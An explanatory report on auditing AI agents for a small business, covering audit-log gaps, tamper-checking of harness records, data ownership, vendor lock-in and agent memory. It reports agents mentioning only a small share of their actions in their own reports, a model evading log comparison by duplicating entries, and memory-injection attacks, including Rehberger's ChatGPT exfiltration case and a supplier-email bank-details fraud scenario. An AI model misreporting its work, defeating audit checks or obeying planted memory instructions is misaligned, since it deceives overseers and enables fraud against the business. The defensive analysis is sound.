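In July 2025 Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, could summarise a file without the audit log showing which file it had read. His article for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, says this happened when a user asked Copilot not to link to the file, and could also happen by chance. He reported it to Microsoft on 4 July. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and let him publish from the following day, but told him it didn't plan to notify customers. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025). Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the request after the fix and found that the log listed the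 files.

A log can also leave out a whole product. An archived version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that audit logs didn't capture activity in Cowork, an agent for office work, and advised customers who needed audit trails not to use it for regulated work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a trial service that closes much of this gap, though not for sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Customers also have to turn the recording on, and Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that earlier activity can't be added to the record later.

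Other entries disappear by accident. Agent systems often send their records through relay programs, and a relay that stops can lose the records that arrive while it is down. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions through standard logging software and shut down two relays for 15 to 45 seconds in runs of about two minutes. On average, 6.8% of the actions then went unrecorded.

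The agent's own report can't fill these gaps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined coding sessions and found that agents mentioned only 9.4% of their actions in their reports. A summary has to be shorter than a log, but a manager who reads only the summary will miss most of what the agent did.

### A record that only the harness writes

Even when every relay works, the harness usually writes the only record of what it did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present can check such a record. They first had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly coding tools, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model found none. Only three of the frameworks kept an append-only log of their own.

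A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no such record. No person rechecked these verdicts, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. A commercial refund platform might do better, so the shop should ask its vendor.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider and made the agent write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs, the agent left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it was certain to do. The test is still a useful warning because, as Zhao notes, firms often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails.

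Some records had gaps even without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts it for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 cases.

The refused calls never ran, so these records left out attempts but no completed actions. Attempts can still matter to an auditor. If the shop's agent keeps asking for refunds that the harness refuses, the manager should know before one gets through. Gaps like these were uncommon in the other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

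Careful reading is a poor defence. Dai and colleagues took 115 records from five coding harnesses and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or invented. They showed the originals and the copies separately to three models and to human volunteers, and asked whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
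| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also rejected two in five sound records, so Claude was the better judge despite missing half of the alterations. Dai and colleagues had refined the alterations until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered version when shown both, so cruder alterations would probably be easier to catch.

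The same models correctly identified the software fault behind a task in 74% to 91% of runs. A record can therefore be good enough for finding a bug but still be weak evidence in a dispute.

### Checking the log against a second writer

A second writer is a system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. Dai and colleagues built one into their test environment. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared this record with the harness's own to find items the harness had omitted, which appeared only in the second writer's record, and items it had invented or changed, which appeared only in the harness's.

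In the most careful test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before starting any of the 84 runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of those 84, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After Dai and colleagues added exemptions for harmless differences, only one false alarm remained. A business that sets up such a comparison will probably need a similar period of adjustment.

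The safest place for a second writer is where an action takes effect. In another test, the harness changed a failed result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of traffic with the model then contained the same false result as the harness's record. Only the log of programs revealed the change, because it held the failed program's exit code, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. But that log held only the exit code, not the program's full output, so it would not reveal a change to the details of that output.

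The shop already has several systems in such places. Its payment provider records refunds, and its mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email passes through, records messages. The database can log changes and, if the shop turns this on, reads. The authorisation server records approvals. The shop mainly needs to export these records and compare them with the agent's log:

| Transaction | Agent's log | Payment provider's record | What the comparison shows |
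|---|---|---|---|
| R-101 | £45 | £45 | The records agree |
| R-102 | £60 | £600 | One amount is wrong |
| R-103 | £30 | None | The refund failed, is still pending or never existed |
| R-104 | None | £190 | The log is missing a refund |

Finding both discrepancies requires checking in both directions. Looking up each logged refund in the provider's record would miss R-104, which isn't in the log, and looking up each of the provider's refunds in the log would miss R-103, which isn't in the provider's record.

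Each payment should also match only one log entry. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to add false entries without detection. It succeeded only by duplicating genuine entries, which worked all 35 times. They then allowed each original to match only once, and the next 50 attempts failed.

An unmatched refund still needs investigating. In Zhao's example, an agent's log lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the same account. The shop can at least rule out the last explanation by giving the agent its own account.

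A single refund missing from the log shows that the log is incomplete. Zhao shows that signatures and checkpoints on the agent's own log can never prove it complete, because omitting an action changes neither. For that, the shop needs a second record that would have shown any omission. The mail gateway's record is not enough if the agent can also send email through a webmail site in a browser. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking every network route except the one they logged.

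Whoever needs convincing must also see the second writer as independent. The shop's mail gateway may satisfy its own manager, but a supplier could object that the shop's staff run it. A bank's record would be harder to dispute. Dai and colleagues had the same weakness because they ran their own second writer, so they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched.

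### Estimating what every record missed

Sometimes no single system records everything the agent does. Theodoro uses capture-recapture, a method from population studies, to estimate how many actions none of the systems recorded.

Suppose the agent's log lists 90 database changes. A comparison of the database before and after the agent's work reveals 80 changes, of which 72 are also in the log. The log therefore caught 72 of those 80, or 90%. If it caught the same share of all changes, its 90 entries imply a total of 100. The two records together contain 98 different changes, so about two are in neither:

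missing = (only in the log × only in the database) ÷ in both = (18 × 8) ÷ 72 = 2

In Theodoro's experiment with the interrupted relays, the estimate's 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Before the analysis, he excluded another 23 runs that had faults, mostly in their timing. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to just under 90%.

The method depends on records that fail independently. When Theodoro left out the record of the final state and used only the two logs that had passed through the relays, the range contained the true total in just 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed entries from both logs.

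The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The range then contained the true total only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Somebody hiding particular actions could easily create that pattern, so the method suits accidental losses better than deliberate concealment. It also gives only a number, so the shop would learn that about two changes are missing but not which ones.

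Any comparison also needs a reliable way to match entries. In one of Theodoro's simulated workplaces, the range contained the true total 94.6% of the time when records shared exact identifiers, but only 40.1% when software matched them by what the action did. The shop would have the same difficulty matching two £45 refunds for cracked kettles on the same day, unless both records of each refund carried the same transaction number.

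### What an entry must contain

A log can have an entry for every action and still not answer an auditor's questions. Nian and colleagues divide what an audit needs into five dimensions:

- Action recoverability is whether someone can reconstruct what happened. An entry that records a database query without its content shows that the agent looked something up, but not what.
- Lifecycle coverage is whether the record includes the surrounding steps, such as blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers.
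- Policy checkability is whether the record contains the facts that a rule depends on.
- Responsibility attribution is whether an auditor can trace an action back to whoever started it. If the refund agent asks the finance agent to pay, an entry that names only the finance agent breaks the chain.
- Evidence integrity is whether the record shows later changes, which is the job of hash chains and checkpoints.

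A failure in any one of them can spoil an audit. On policy checkability, Nian and colleagues proved that one missing field can leave a rule undecidable, so the shop has to choose which fields to log before the agent starts work.

On lifecycle coverage, they leave open how to tell a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that each stage may need explicit entries when it starts and ends.

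The draft by Kasselman and co-authors sets a minimum list of fields for agents' audit records. Here is how it compares with what the shop would need for the cookery school's £4,000 refund:

| Field | Example | In the draft's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | The refund agent's own account | Yes |
| Person represented | Customer service manager | Yes, if there is one |
| Tool | Refund function | Yes |
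| Arguments | Order number, £4,000, the school's card | No |
| Approval | Grant number, finance manager | The authorisation decision, but not the grant or approver |
| Result | Paid, with the provider's reference number | No |
| Version | Versions of the model, harness and refund policy | No |
| Time | Date and time, with a transaction number | Yes |

The draft also requires entries for withdrawn permissions and for risk assessments that affected a decision. Its broader aim is that a business should be able to reconstruct what an agent did, but a log could contain every listed field and still not make this possible if it omits the arguments.

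An IETF working group has since adopted the document, and IETF records show that a new version replaced it in September 2026. Zhao found that the seven minimum fields in the new version still leave out the arguments. The new version remains a draft, so the list of fields may change.

Some products also leave out arguments by default. According to Anthropic's lesson for administrators, current versions of Cowork export activity data to a customer's monitoring system without prompts, responses or tool inputs unless the customer turns them on. The shop should therefore look at a real exported entry before relying on a vendor's promise to log every action.

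Recording arguments calls for caution because they often contain personal data. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields an audit needs, and limit who can access them and how long they are stored. Zhao's sample entries record a fingerprint of an email's attachment instead of the attachment itself. The fingerprint can prove that the agent sent the approved file, but it can't show what the file contained if nobody kept a copy.

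The agent's entries for the approval and the result are only claims about what other systems did, so each should include a reference that an auditor can look up, such as the grant number in the authorisation server's log or the refund number on the payment provider's statement. Acciarri and Sullivan likewise recommend shared identifiers, since each business platform otherwise records only its own part of a transaction. Another draft, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), proposes that every participant write its own record and pass on the information that links it to the others. Independent logging by a third party would be optional.

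Policy version numbers are easy to leave out of the log because they seldom matter on the day of the action. If the shop raises its approval limit from £200 to £300 in March, a £250 refund without approval breaks the old rule but not the new one. An auditor who reads the log in December needs to know which policy the gate was using, and can't tell from the refund's date if the gate received the new policy late.

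## What it means to own the data an agent uses

To compare its agent's log with other records, the kitchenware shop must be able to get those records, and some of them sit on other companies' servers. A contract that states "you own your data" doesn't settle whether it can. The phrase covers several separate powers:

- to read the data
- to export it in a form that other software can use
- to correct it
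- to delete it, including the vendor's copies
- to forbid its use for training models
- to decide where it is kept
- to give another supplier access to it

A business can have some of these without the rest. If the shop can read its agent's conversations only one screen at a time, it has no practical way to export a year of them. A business also can't tell where its data is from the vendor's address on the contract. Anthropic's customers in Britain and the EU sign with its Irish company, but that alone doesn't keep their data in Ireland.

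### Why the law seldom treats data as property

Property law developed around physical things, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information, which people can copy without taking the original. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because confidential information was not property that could be stolen.

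This can help a customer. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a data-management firm refused to release a publisher's subscriber database until the publisher paid its bill, as a garage may do with a car it has repaired. The Court of Appeal ruled against the firm because nobody can physically possess a database.

Many records also have no obvious single owner. The customer, the shop, the payment provider and the supplier all have some claim to the record of a cracked kettle. The EU and the UK give the maker of a database a right to stop others from extracting much of it, but that right doesn't oblige a vendor to hand anything over.

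Powers over data therefore depend mostly on three other kinds of law. Contracts can grant any of the seven powers, but they bind only the parties that sign them. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The shop may weaken its claim to this protection if it pastes its suppliers' prices into a tool whose vendor has no duty to keep them confidential.

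Data protection law mainly gives rights to the people the data describes. A customer can make a shop correct her address, but the shop can't use her right to data portability to leave its vendor. However, the GDPR requires a vendor that handles personal data on a business's behalf to delete or return that data when the service ends, whichever the business chooses. UK law has the same rule.

### What the agent handles

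The powers matter to different degrees for each kind of data:

| Data | Example at the shop | Power most likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Orders, customers' details, supplier prices | Giving another supplier's agent access |
| Prompts | A customer's email and the refund rules, as sent to the model | Deleting the vendor's copy |
| Outputs | A drafted email to a supplier | Stopping others from using the same text |
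| Action logs | Each refund call, with its arguments and result | Exporting the log, if only the vendor's harness keeps it |
| Staff corrections | The manager cuts a refund from £45 to £30 and explains why | Forbidding the vendor to reuse them |

For action logs, which are append-only, correcting a wrong entry has to mean adding a second one.

Staff corrections are easy to overlook, but they may be the most valuable item in the table because they record how an experienced manager decides. Their legal status can depend on how she submits them. If she types a correction into the conversation, it is an input, which the shop keeps. If she sends it through a "report a problem" form, the vendor may treat it as feedback, which both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms let the vendor use freely. The shop could tell staff to keep business details out of such forms. Whatever the agent saves from these corrections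 is part of its memory, which raises separate difficulties.

### Three vendors' terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 have nearly identical ownership clauses. OpenAI has since issued new terms, but ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks published contracts, found the ownership clause still there in July. Slack, a workplace messaging service with its own AI features, takes a similar position in its *Privacy Principles*.

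| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The customer keeps its inputs and owns the outputs | The same | Customers own their data |
| Training | Forbidden | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Generative models only if the customer opts in; aggregated data may improve the service |
| Retention and deletion | Destroys content on request, except backups and copies the law requires | Deletes content within 30 days of the contract's end, except abusive content and data the law requires | The language models keep nothing after a request |

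Vendors promise less about ownership than it may seem. Anthropic assigns the customer its rights in the outputs "(if any)", and there may be none. Under the American case *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, purely AI-generated work gets no copyright, according to the legal website Terms.Law (2024). The clause therefore stops Anthropic from claiming the shop's emails, but it doesn't let the shop stop a competitor whose agent writes the same ones. That hardly matters for a refund email. For a supplier's price list, the shop needs confidentiality, which Anthropic's terms provide by treating everything the customer sends and receives as the customer's confidential information.

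Ownership is less clear when an agent fetches data from another program. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, content that ChatGPT retrieves from a connected application belongs to neither the customer nor OpenAI, and the application's own terms may apply to it. Read literally, this would include the shop's own orders when ChatGPT fetches them from the shop's order system. The clause can hardly take away rights the shop already had, but the shop gains no new rights when the agent repeats the data.

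The terms can also change. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* didn't list preventing abuse among the permitted uses of customer content, and it prohibited using that content to improve the service. The May 2025 agreement added abuse prevention to the permitted uses and allowed service improvement with the customer's consent. Anthropic may change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. A customer who dislikes the change can leave at any time but then loses access to the service, so it should export what it needs first. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and cap most other claims at the past year's fees.

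### Why vendors keep some data

Vendors have good reason to keep data for a while to detect abuse. Suppose someone steals the shop's credentials and has the agent issue one small refund a day. No single request looks suspicious, so a vendor that deletes each one immediately can't see the pattern or help the shop work out afterwards what happened. OpenAI reserves the right to keep abusive content even after a contract ends, which makes sense if the customer is responsible for the abuse.

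Improving the service is a weaker reason for a vendor to use customer data. Slack argues that it must study how people use its product to personalise and improve it, and promises that outsiders will never be able to trace an improvement to a particular customer. That may be acceptable for ranking search results, but an agent's records reveal more because they contain the steps by which a business does its work.

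The investor Tunguz wrote in July 2026 that such records, known as trajectories, can improve a vendor's models, and that the companies producing them for AI developers have combined revenues of roughly $10 billion. He expects businesses to demand full deletion because he doesn't think anonymisation is reliable enough yet. He also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who warned that companies pay for AI twice, once in money and again in the knowledge they must reveal to make it useful. Microsoft both works and competes with the AI developers, so Nadella has his own reasons for giving this warning.

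Promises about training also don't cover everything a vendor's software might collect. Tunguz describes a security researcher who took apart xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, and found that it had uploaded a developer's code to xAI's servers in a session that made no AI calls. Few customers could have found this themselves, though xAI has since turned it off.

The shop could reasonably let the vendor keep its data for 30 days to detect abuse, but not use it to improve the service. Abuse detection needs recent data from every customer because abusers won't volunteer theirs, while the vendor can improve its service with data from customers who agree.

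### When a court stops deletion

Nearly every promise to delete data has an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 that exception affected a very large number of people. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May the federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. Days later the court refused to narrow the order, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, an account by the law firm Duane Morris.

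According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team. It also covered customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, unless they had a "zero data retention" agreement. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

The exemption for Enterprise customers was less secure than the one for zero data retention. OpenAI still held Enterprise customers' data, and they were exempt only because the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded them. Another judge might decide otherwise. With zero data retention, OpenAI never stored the prompts or answers, so it had nothing to preserve. A small shop would more likely have been on the Team plan. If it had promised its own customers to delete their messages within 30 days, it would have broken that promise through no fault of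 its own and without being a party to the case.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs for accounts linked to a list of website domains that the publishers named. In October, OpenAI said the remaining data was stored securely and only a small legal and security team could access it.

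Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage because paying API customers might switch to a provider whose retention policy no court had overridden. Switching would have helped them only until their new provider was sued. Anthropic's terms also make an exception for legal requirements, as will those of any vendor that obeys the law.

Zero data retention is a better protection, but it requires the shop to keep a good record itself. Dai and colleagues checked a log against the provider's stored copies, and with zero retention there are no such copies.

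### When a platform shuts out other agents

Businesses are now most visibly losing the power to give another supplier access to their data. On 29 May 2025, Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced limits on how outside apps may store, use and share data from Slack. The limits applied to new apps at once and to existing apps from 30 June. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) explains that the new terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies and the use of the data in language models. Slack's earlier terms (2022) had none of these bans, although they already forbade using the API to compete with Slack.

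The change affected companies such as Glean, which had copied its customers' Slack messages into an index so that employees could search all their work tools at once. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that the block applied even where customers had given permission. Glean told its customers that their data was now locked inside Slack and that Glean's results would depend on the quality of Slack's own search.

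Slack gave data protection and security as its reasons. These have some merit, since every outside index is another copy that someone could steal. But Salesforce also sells AI products that compete with Glean's. Customers who had weighed the risk and accepted it could no longer choose to take it.

The restriction is narrower than it first sounded. In October 2025 Slack (2025) stressed that the limits apply to apps distributed to other organisations, not those a customer builds for itself. Outside apps can still search Slack through an interface, and Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes passing the results to a language model. So an outside agent can answer a question from Slack messages, but its vendor can't keep a copy of them. That difference would matter if the kitchenware shop wanted an agent to find every complaint about one supplier over three years.

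SAP (2026), the German company whose software runs the accounts, stock and orders of many large firms, went further in April. Unless customers use routes that SAP endorses, its policy prohibits connecting its interfaces to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", which is a fair definition of an agent. The policy also bars large-scale data extraction outside those routes and lets SAP slow or cut off access for customers who break the rules.

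In slides explaining the policy, SAP (2026) argues that automated traffic is growing several times faster than human use and that its interfaces were never designed to handle it. It says customers may use any outside AI platform that connects through an endorsed route based on open protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* reports that SAP's chief customer officer described a stricter policy, under which agents could get in only through Joule, SAP's own assistant. Tredger (2026) reports in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* that by the end of October SAP's technology chief was promising "full interoperability" through an agent gateway. Customers would have taken a risk by planning their software around any one of these statements.

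SAP doesn't dispute that customers own their data. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* reports that SAP separates ownership from the technical routes to the data, which it controls. An SAP-sponsored VentureBeat article adds that an agent working through a customer's records also absorbs SAP's model of how orders, deliveries and invoices relate. That is a fair objection to copying the whole model, but it is less convincing when an agent looks up one late delivery, because the customer's records mean little without the structure that connects them.

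The other worry is cost. SAP's chief executive has said that customers won't have to pay to reach their own data. But SAP already charges when outside systems create documents in its software, and E3 Magazine warns that the bills could escalate as agents read and write on a much larger scale. In *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advises customers to get four things in writing: protection for existing integrations, fair-use thresholds, prices for 2027 and a guaranteed level of service for the interfaces. SAP has also released a patch that closes one interface many customers use to move data out in bulk, and they can postpone the patch only until 31 December 2026.

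Some vendors are already working around platform restrictions. At a recent conference, Salesforce showed an agent entering suppliers into SAP by itself. Salesforce says the agent used the ordinary screens, as a person would, and never called the protected interfaces. Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, found that some experts saw a clear breach of the policy's spirit and others saw a grey area. A shop that relied on the same method could lose its agent as soon as the platform objected.

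### The EU's right to leave

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud and similar online services a right to switch providers. A hosted agent will usually count as such a service, although the drafters had cloud storage and business software in mind.

The customer has to give at most two months' notice. The vendor then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, and then the vendor must erase it. The vendor may charge what the switch costs it until 12 January 2027, when switching becomes free for the customer.

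The Act defines exportable data broadly, including the customer's inputs, the service's outputs and the metadata generated by the customer's use of the service. This should cover prompts, outputs and much of the action log. The definition excludes the vendor's trade secrets and intellectual property. A vendor might argue that part of a log reveals how its harness works, but it must list such exclusions in the contract and must not let them delay the customer's switch.

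Some of these duties also apply when a customer keeps its first service and runs a second alongside it, as an SAP customer does when it uses another company's agent. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether an approved gateway is enough to comply. The Act also presumes a contract term is unfair if one business imposes it on another without negotiation and the term prevents the weaker party from getting a copy of its own data.

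In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules in its Digital Omnibus package. The change would mainly benefit smaller vendors and providers of custom-made services, for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. A business with such a contract should check the text in force before it relies on these rights. The Act protects only customers in the EU, wherever the vendor is based, so a shop in the UK can't invoke it.

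### What the US government asks for

The US has no general equivalent, but the federal government sets terms for its own purchases. Its standard clause on rights in data mostly doesn't address ownership. The government gets "unlimited rights" in data first produced under the contract, and the contractor can often keep the copyright. Unlimited rights are nearly as good as ownership for a buyer who wants to use the data and pass it on to the next supplier.

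In April 2025 the White House budget office added rules for AI in memorandum M-25-22. Agencies must bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on non-public government data without explicit consent. They must also guard against vendor lock-in, for instance by requiring portable data and models, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. GSA's proposed clause would go further than the older approach by claiming ownership of custom developments as well as data.

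The kitchenware shop lacks that bargaining power, and a vendor that had to give up its custom work would probably charge more. The portability terms are more useful to copy because they list what a departing customer needs and because agencies settle them before awarding the contract, when the vendor can still lose the sale.

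## Who controls the agent's memory

A good contract can entitle the kitchenware shop to a copy of everything its agent has stored, but it can't make the copy useful to another agent. Its usefulness depends on what kind of memory it is, where it is stored and how much of it only the old harness can interpret.

### Four kinds of memory

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. It appears to remember because the harness adds earlier material to the text it sends. At the shop, that material takes four forms:

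| Kind | Example | What a change of vendor could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | A customer's messages about a kettle, and the result of the order lookup | The thread of an unfinished case |
| Compressed summary | "Kettle arrived cracked, photo received, customer prefers a refund" | Details the summary left out, if only the vendor has the original |
| Stored fact | "Third cracked kettle from this supplier in a month" | The date and source of the fact |
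| Learned procedure | "For breakages, ask for a photo before refunding" | Who set the rule, and why |

Any part of an agent's memory can be stored in the deployer's own files or database, inside a vendor's product, or behind a vendor's interface. If it is inside a vendor's product, staff may be able to view and edit it on a settings page. If it is behind an interface, the deployer's software sends a request and receives an answer that the memory has influenced, but never receives the memory itself.

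One programmer's tools may use several of these places at once. In *Agent memory needs its OpenTelemetry moment*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Thines (2026) lists instruction files in each project, a folder where an agent writes its own notes, facts that GitHub's Copilot keeps on GitHub's servers, and a separate program that stores a web of linked facts. He complains that none of these formats works with the others. He overstates the problem for plain text files, which any agent can open, but a new agent can't tell from the format alone which notes are standing rules and which are out of date.

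### Chase's three degrees of lock-in

Chase argues that whoever controls the harness controls the memory, because the harness selects what the model sees, what survives compaction and whether the agent may rewrite its own instructions. He quotes Sarah Wooders of Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, who compares adding memory to a harness as a separate part to trying "to plug driving into a car". He describes three degrees of lock-in:

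- Mildly bad: the vendor stores the state of a conversation on its servers, as OpenAI's Responses API does. The deployer can't resume that conversation with another company's model.
- Bad: the deployer uses a closed harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The harness may leave files on the deployer's computers, but the deployer doesn't know how it uses them, so another harness can't pick up where it stopped.
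- Worst: the whole harness, including long-term memory, runs behind the vendor's interface, as with Claude Managed Agents. The deployer may see some of the memory or none of it.

The first degree would cause the shop little trouble, because it could finish its open refund cases before leaving. At the third, the shop could lose a year of notes about customers and suppliers.

Chase also sees a commercial motive for vendors to control memory. He argues that the main models have such similar interfaces that customers can switch easily if the vendor stores nothing for them, but that stored memory makes switching harder. As evidence that memory matters, he describes what happened when someone deleted an email assistant he had used for months. He built another from the same template and had to teach it his preferences and tone again. This is a single anecdote, and Chase's company offers an open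 harness, Deep Agents, as the remedy, but the problem will be familiar to most people who have replaced an experienced colleague.

Chase's assistant ran on his own company's platform, and its memory was lost anyway, so controlling a memory doesn't keep it safe. Somebody has to make backups, restrict access and install security updates, and a vendor with a full-time team will often do this better than a business with no engineer. A business that keeps notes on a laptop about which customers claim refunds too often also risks exposing them if the laptop is lost. For a small business, having the vendor run the memory and copying it every night is probably better than relying entirely on the vendor or on itself, provided the copy is readable.

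Whether an agent's memory is readable depends more on its format than on whether the harness is open. Chase gives the example of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which is open source but compacts conversations into an encrypted summary that can't be used outside OpenAI's systems. Claude Code is closed but takes standing instructions from a plain text file called CLAUDE.md. Chase's argument still holds for how the harness loads that file and what it drops when space runs short, since neither is visible in the file. But a new harness doesn't need to behave identically as long as it can read the same notes and make sensible use of them.

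Chase accepts that separate memory systems may make sense once the industry has settled on good practice, but he thinks memory is still too immature to separate from the harness.

### Why an export can fail

A company that leaves an AI vendor may need more than readable files. *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose AI contract ends on a Friday. On Monday the software team carries on, because its code, tests and arguments are in a system that doesn't depend on the vendor. The policy team still has its finished documents but can no longer explain them, because the sources behind each edit, the suggestions that reviewers rejected and the authority for the final approval were only in conversations with the vendor's assistant.

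The shop could lose just as much in a single line of its export. Suppose the line is "Refund chipped mugs without asking for a photo". The manager allowed this in November because a courier had dropped a pallet, and she meant it to stop at Christmas. The old conversation included the reason and the end date, but the note has neither. A new agent that loads the note will still refund chipped mugs without a photo in July, so the shop would have been better off not exporting the note.

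Moving memory to a new harness can also fail for more mechanical reasons. A learned procedure may call for a tool that the new harness lacks or has under another name. Many memory systems also find relevant notes by using a particular model to convert them into lists of numbers. If the new system uses a different model, the old numbers won't match, and it has to recompute them from the original text. This is impossible if the export contains only the numbers.

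Zinner asks what a business can replace "without forgetting how to function". He thinks the answer depends on whether the business controls the lasting record of its work, not on who owns the hardware. A company that controls this record can keep its abilities even if it rents every model it uses, but running its own models can still leave it helpless if the record is scattered across employees' private chats. He considers this scattering the most common situation, and a dangerous one because it looks like successful adoption. Engineers and lawyers keep their prompts in different places, and nobody in purchasing could list what the company would lose if a given contract ended.

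The briefing draws partly on exit drills at Zinner's own publication, Future Shock, and advertises lessons from eighty "successor runs" (a successor is the replacement that has to take over the work). Eighty runs within one organisation are much weaker evidence than exits by even a handful of different companies, because they share the same files, habits and people. *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web* (Zinner, 2026) says that one person and a bot run Future Shock, and the bot is also named as the briefing's co-author. Publishing a newsletter is also very different from paying refunds. The briefing is conceptual by its own description and is best used that way. It explains convincingly what can go missing, but gives no basis for estimating how often a business's export will fail.

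Its advice that a business should turn repeated staff corrections into written rules or test cases is still sensible. If the shop's manager had written the mug exception and its end date into the refund policy, any agent could have followed it and the shop would have had less memory to move.

### False and planted memories

An agent's saved notes may be wrong even if they transfer intact between systems. An instruction planted in an email normally affects the current task, but if the agent saves it, it can affect every later task. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document or web page could make ChatGPT store false memories, including an instruction to send copies of the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI blocked the route he used to extract the data.

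At the shop, an attack could begin with an ordinary email that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details, which the agent saves. Three weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, and the agent proposes to pay it into the saved account. The manager sees the exact amount and the account, which matches the agent's notes, and approves the payment. The approval gate has worked as designed, but the fraud depended on the agent's earlier decision to save the bank details, which nobody reviewed.

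The shop can put saving a note behind the approval gate, like any other action. The manager should review only the notes that affect who gets paid, how much, or what needs approval, because approving every note would wear her out. Better still, the agent shouldn't keep such things in memory at all. It can look up bank details in the accounts system, where changing them already requires a phone call to the supplier, and the £200 limit should be set in the gate. A planted note could then still mislead the agent, but it couldn't redirect a payment or raise the limit.

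For everything else, the harness should save each change as a new version instead of overwriting the old one, so that mistakes are easier to find and undo. Each version needs a label with its date, the email or person it came from, and whether anyone confirmed it. The harness should write the label from its own records, because the model might copy the words "confirmed by the manager" from an attacker's email. The log should record when the agent saved each note and which notes were in its context when it acted. Otherwise, the shop could discover a false note without being able to tell which refunds it influenced.

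Correcting an error in the agent's memory can take more than editing one note, because the agent may have based other notes on it. If the agent wrongly recorded that a customer had made a fraudulent claim, it may since have written a summary describing her as a risk, and deleting the first note would leave that summary in place. Labels that record which earlier notes each note was based on let somebody trace the error from one note to the next.

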